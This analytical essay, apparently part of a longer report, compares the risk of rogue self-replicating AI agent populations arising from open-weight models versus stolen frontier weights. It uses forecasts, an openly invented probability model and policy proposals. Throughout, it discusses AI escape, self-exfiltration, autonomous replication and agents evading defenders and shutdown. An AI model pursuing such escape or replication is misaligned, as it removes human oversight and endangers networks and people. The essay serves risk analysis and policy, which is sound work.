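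Early warning is the least certain of the defenders' advantages. Hugging Face caught the July attack because an AI system for sorting security alerts flagged it. A model's developer can also warn the public before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But competition is shortening the warning time. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, the head of a testing company said outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get five days. And if nobody detects a theft, defenders get no warning until the agents appear.

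So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that AI has found for defenders. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws and knew of attacks on only two of them. This is mildly encouraging, but those flaws are public because somebody reported them, and a rogue population would look for flaws that nobody had reported.

Defenders have the greatest advantages in data centres, where a population running a stolen frontier model would probably have to operate. A small open-weight model is easier to hide elsewhere, so a population running one might last longer, even though it would never have a better model than the defenders.

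## How do the probabilities compare, and which assumptions decide the answer?

The rough estimate below, whose inputs are all invented, gives open-weight models about a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a rogue population that lasts, and stolen frontier weights about half that. Stolen weights become the likelier source if thieves lose control of more than a fifth of the models they steal, and there is almost no evidence on how often this would happen. People who have written about the danger also disagree, mostly over how capable an agent must be to survive on its own.

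### Who expects downloadable models to come first

Zhou and Freeman expect small open-weight models to become capable of replicating on household devices within months. Nolan explains that such models would be harder to contain than frontier ones. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, so they have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Even at half a byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would fill 32 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

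The 2025 essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and takes basic precautions. Governments and frontier developers will probably fit that assumption even in a race, according to the essay, because they have the money and the motive, but individuals who build on open models may take no precautions at all. The essay also argues that a single developer could create this danger by releasing one powerful open model.

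*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* points out that many individual bad actors are disturbed and behave irrationally. An agent without an owner might therefore appeal to them, even though it would be useless to a sensible criminal. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticizes well-known scenarios for leaving out open models that are only a year behind the frontier.

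### The case that it takes a frontier model

*We Have No Plan* reports what several leading control researchers said when asked about open models in August 2024. Most were much less worried about them than about models inside frontier companies. They mainly argued that dangerous behaviour would appear first in the more capable closed models, giving the world time to react, if necessary by stopping open releases, before downloadable models caught up.

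Events in 2026 have mostly counted against the second half of that argument. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because of its skill at building exploits, but in August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has similar skills. The researchers could reply that the real alarm hasn't sounded yet, because building exploits is not the same as escaping human control. But nobody has agreed on what would count as an alarm, a difficulty the essay predicted. The essay was too pessimistic about secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their agents' break-ins, although Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems first.

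The argument that only a frontier model could sustain a population also depends on how capable a model must be to do so. In August 2025 Grey and Segerie cited an estimate that autonomous replication would require a model to complete tasks that take people weeks, while GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If "weeks" means two 40-hour working weeks and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the best public models would reach 80 hours in about five and a half months. Open-weight models, which are 6.5 months behind, would reach it in about a year, and between those two dates only a stolen or escaped model could sustain a population.

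The threshold is doubtful because open-weight models with time horizons far shorter than a week have already copied themselves in laboratory tests. If an agent does need the ability to do weeks-long tasks, it probably needs it to earn money and evade defenders, which those tests left out.

### Doubts about both routes

Other people think neither danger is close. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew scepticism from cybersecurity specialists in September when he suggested that within a year AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. Kurtzer, the software executive who criticised Anthropic's experiments, told the company to stop confusing "speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities".

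Experts who spoke to Live Science about Palisade's study also thought it too soon to panic, but one of them, Casanova-Mazet, considered the trajectory new because Anthropic's models had improved so much within a year. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark multiplied the success rates of Guan and colleagues' worm for finding a weakness (80 per cent), exploiting it (53 per cent) and copying itself (88 per cent) to get about 37 per cent for a complete attack. He found that high enough to be concerning but low enough to make the test useful for tracking future models.

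A rogue agent would also be at an economic disadvantage in any market it entered. It would have to compete for computing power with everyone else who wants it, including criminals who keep their agents under control. Those criminals can use a better model hosted by a provider, and they don't have to let their agents spend the proceeds on copying themselves. This is a strong reason to doubt that a rogue population could rent its machines, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could run on hijacked devices that nobody else wants.

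### In defence of open weights

More than 50 companies eventually backed the July open letter in support of open-weight models. Hiscott and Hendrycks summarise its argument as being that open models give businesses wider access to AI and increase competition and innovation. The letter doesn't call for every model to be open, and it allows for "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems".

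*We Have No Plan* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the worry that models "may unintentionally self-replicate." He replies that open models should be safer because many people can examine them. This argument is reasonable for accidents caused by a hidden flaw in a model, but it is weaker for a population that somebody launches on purpose, because examining the weights doesn't stop anyone from running them.

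Supporters of open weights have better evidence on defence and research. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack when commercial models refused. Palisade and the team behind the Canadian worm also needed open weights, since outsiders need a model's weights to test whether it copies them. Hiscott and Hendrycks reply that attackers generally benefit more than defenders. They argue, for example, that if a pathogen were released, AI could speed up a vaccine but not enough to prevent many deaths. The comparison fits unpatched household devices fairly well, but it fits a company that can update its software overnight much less well.

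Commercial interests run in both directions. Anthropic sells closed models, while several of the companies that signed the letter use Chinese open ones.

### What the published forecasts cover

In April 2025, traders on the Manifold question *AI Warning Signs* gave an 82 per cent chance that an AI system would copy itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030 without continued human control. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 31 per cent a year. But the copies don't have to last to count, and they could run on either open or stolen weights.

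Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had a median forecast of November 2026, but from only two forecasters. That forecast is also for when a model first becomes able to replicate, which could be years before one does so in the wild.

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* comes closer to comparing the routes, because its scenario includes both. The first wave begins in mid-2026, when a developer publishes a capable enough model and people send out copies with instructions and some cryptocurrency. By November about 100,000 copies are running, 70 per cent of them to make money. In February 2027 China steals a frontier model and uses it for hacking. Some copies of that model rent their own computing power, and somebody at a cloud company notices, copies the weights and sells access to them. Within a month anyone with enough hardware can run the stolen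 model, and it replaces most of the existing rogue population.

In this scenario, open weights come first and stolen weights later take over. Its timeline proved too fast, since the first wave was due in mid-2026 and nobody has reported such a population, but the order could still be right. The accompanying "Initiation Forecast" considers other ways the first wave might begin.

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, takes a more mathematical approach. It models two competing pools of AI work, one cooperative and one uncooperative, each of which can propagate itself. The outcome depends on how often cooperative development leaks uncooperative systems, how much misbehaviour people can detect and how fast they correct it. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain rates. The model's leak rate doesn't distinguish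 released weights from stolen ones, and neither the Manifold question nor the Metaculus one gives separate probabilities for them.

### A worked estimate

Without a direct forecast, we can still use a calculation with invented inputs to see what the answer depends on. In this calculation, a population "lasts" if it is still running after a year.

For the open route, suppose that 10,000 people have the skill and equipment to start an ungoverned agent on an open-weight model, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The expected number of starts is then 0.1 a year, or one a decade, and the chance of at least one in a year is

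1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

If one start in ten leads to a lasting population, the yearly chance of such a population is about 1 per cent.

For the stolen route, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody steals frontier weights, a 10 per cent chance that the thief then loses control of them, and a 50 per cent chance that the resulting agents last. The survival figure is higher than on the open route because the agents are more capable. The yearly chance is

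0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.5 per cent.

If thieves lose control half the time, the probability for the stolen-weights route is 2.5 per cent, well above that for the open route. The two probabilities are equal if thieves lose control 20 per cent of the time.

The calculation leaves out a frontier model that copies out its own weights, which would add to the total for frontier weights, and a frontier agent that gets loose and installs a downloadable model, which would add to the total for open weights. *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* suggests a mixed case, in which a frontier AI gets out because its developer publishes it. That could be counted as either an escape or a release.

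### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Range | Yearly chance for that route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open: capable users | 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.1% to 9.5% | No count |
| Open: yearly chance that a user starts an ungoverned agent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% to 9.5% | A few known projects |
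| Open: chance that a start lasts | 10% | 1% to 50% | 0.1% to 4.9% | Laboratory tests of growth, none of long survival |
| Stolen: yearly chance of theft | 10% | 2% to 50% | 0.1% to 2.5% | Known types of attacker, no confirmed theft |
| Stolen: chance that the thief loses control | 10% | 1% to 50% | 0.05% to 2.5% | Arguments about motives |
| Stolen: chance that the agents last | 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.1% to 0.9% | None |

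On the open route, the number of users and their willingness affect the result only through their product, the expected number of starts. The assumed rate of one start a decade may be too low. Spore.fun and Automaton were both attempts to build agents without owners, made within about two years. Two attempts among 10,000 capable people over two years would be a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 per person. That is ten times the assumed rate and would raise the result to 9.5 per cent.

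But agents like these probably depended on companies that could switch them off, so few would last. Counting such projects as starts should therefore lower the chance that a start lasts, perhaps to 1 per cent, which brings the answer back to about 1 per cent. Changing only one of these inputs gives misleading results.

The laboratory tests support the idea that a launched agent could spread, but they provide little evidence about whether it would last a year. Clark's 37 per cent, for example, is the chance that a single attack on an undefended network succeeds.

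For the stolen route, a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft is fairly cautious. Five serious state operations a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would give 23 per cent. That would raise the final figure to 1.1 per cent and make the two routes almost equally likely. The chance that a thief loses control is harder to estimate. Someone who expects a state to keep the weights in its own data centre might choose 2 per cent, which gives a final figure of 0.1 per cent. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the state lets its agents rent computers from strangers and loses control within a month. Someone who finds that plausible might choose more than 50 per cent. There is no published case of a thief holding frontier weights that could help settle which estimate is better.

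The lack of any reported population so far doesn't settle the matter either. If the two routes together have about a 1.5 per cent chance per year of starting a lasting population, most decades would pass without one.

### Many attempts, one shared obstacle

The open-route calculation treats the attempts as independent, but most of the 10,000 users would choose from the same few models, use similar software and face the same security companies. If GLM-5.3 can't survive on the open internet, it will fail for nearly all of them.

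The 10 per cent chance of lasting could therefore mean two different things. It could mean that each attempt has its own one-in-ten chance of success. Or it could mean that there is a one-in-ten chance that today's open models are good enough, in which case every attempt succeeds, and a nine-in-ten chance that they aren't, in which case every attempt fails. With one start a decade, both versions give about 1 per cent a year. They diverge as the number of starts grows:

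| Expected starts per year | Chance of a lasting population if attempts are independent | Chance if all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% |

The true value is probably between the two columns. A huge number of potential users therefore matters less than it seems to, because making more attempts doesn't help if the same obstacle would stop every attempt.

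Shared circumstances can also make attempts succeed together. Someone might publish a working tool, as one of Mirai's creators published its code, and thousands of people could try it within a month. The average number of starts over many years might be the same as if the attempts were independent, but most years would have none and one year might have dozens. If one attempt succeeded that year, several probably would.

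### Likelier does not mean worse

Expected harm is the probability that a rogue population starts multiplied by the damage it would do. With the original inputs, the open route is twice as likely to start one, so the stolen route carries more expected harm if its population would do more than twice as much damage. If the stolen route's population would do 20 times as much damage, that route's expected harm is ten times as high.

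A large difference is plausible. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that models that are stolen, or that copy their own weights out, could improve themselves or other systems. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, even if it can't cause a catastrophe itself. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI. He also notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a single cluster of only a few. A thief therefore skips training, the stage that governments can police most easily.

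The fictional 2026 population in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* is much less worrying. Its members can fine-tune themselves and improve their software but lack the computing power for serious research. *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, which compares several such scenarios, describes these early agents as too dumb to be a major concern, unlike a far stronger model that escapes in late 2027.

But harm also depends on how many agents there are and how long they last. Even attempts that fail within weeks could do damage, and on these inputs the open route produces ten times as many starts as the stolen route (0.1 a year against 0.01). The case for more expected harm from stolen weights is therefore strongest for rare disasters that require frontier ability, and weakest for everyday extortion and fraud.

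### Limits on open releases

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach to releasing powerful models instead of a choice between open and closed. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe reports in the summer of 2026 that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. China's proposed approval rule for sharing frontier models abroad would let open-source technology through automatically.

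None of these measures would recall the models already in circulation. An American ban would bind American companies, but probably not a criminal abroad with a copy of GLM-5.3. *We Have No Plan* argues that limits would have to be worldwide to work, and that governments would have less than a year to agree on them after the first warning signs in closed models. Enforcement might require severe penalties and intrusive surveillance, since film piracy has continued despite decades of laws against it. The essay makes these points without supporting such limits.

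In the estimate, a successful worldwide limit would leave the number of users at 10,000 but stop their models from improving. Defenders would keep improving, so the chance that a rogue population lasts once started might fall from 10 to 5 per cent, which would halve the probability of the open route to 0.5 per cent. Stolen weights would become more valuable because no downloadable model would catch up with them. If that raised the yearly chance of theft to 12 per cent, the probability of the stolen route would reach 0.6 per cent. The total would fall from about 1.5 to 1.1 per cent, and stolen weights would become the more likely source.

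### Stronger weight security

RAND concluded in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". Since then, RAND has published a design for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, and Anthropic has recommended that the industry protect its weights against ordinary state operations, but neither is a legal requirement.

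Better security makes theft less likely but doesn't reduce the risk from models that anyone can download. If it cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 3 per cent, the chance that stolen weights start a rogue population would fall from 0.5 to 0.15 per cent, a drop of 0.35 percentage points. If thieves lost control of the model half the time, the same improvement would lower that chance from 2.5 to 0.75 per cent, a drop five times as large. Better security would also make self-exfiltration harder, which the estimate doesn't include.

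The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced in Congress, would require developers of covered AI systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. This would help against an agent whose model still runs on the developer's machines, as in the Hugging Face attack, but not against a stolen copy.

### A wider gap between internal and public models

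If developers keep their best models internal for longer, a stolen one has a longer lead over both defenders and downloadable models. Suppose its agents' chance of lasting then rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and the model's greater value attracts enough extra attempts to raise the yearly chance of theft to 15 per cent. The probability for the stolen route then rises to about 1 per cent, the same as for the open route.

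But an internal model has fewer users, partners and data centres through which a thief could reach it. If the chance of theft fell to 7 per cent instead, the better protection would cancel out the longer lead, and the result would stay at about 0.5 per cent. A thief might also guard a more valuable model more carefully. A wider gap therefore makes a stolen model more dangerous, but it doesn't clearly make a rogue population more likely.

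Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would apply to models before release. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the American government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies also asked the government, in an open letter, to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. Slower progress inside the companies would probably narrow the gap if public releases slowed less.

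Barnett goes further and wants governments to be able to stop the training of the most dangerous models. He argues that once such a model exists, a country may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. His plan would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. That would make it harder for any rogue population to run a large model, whether downloaded or stolen, but would do little to stop one from running a small model on television boxes.
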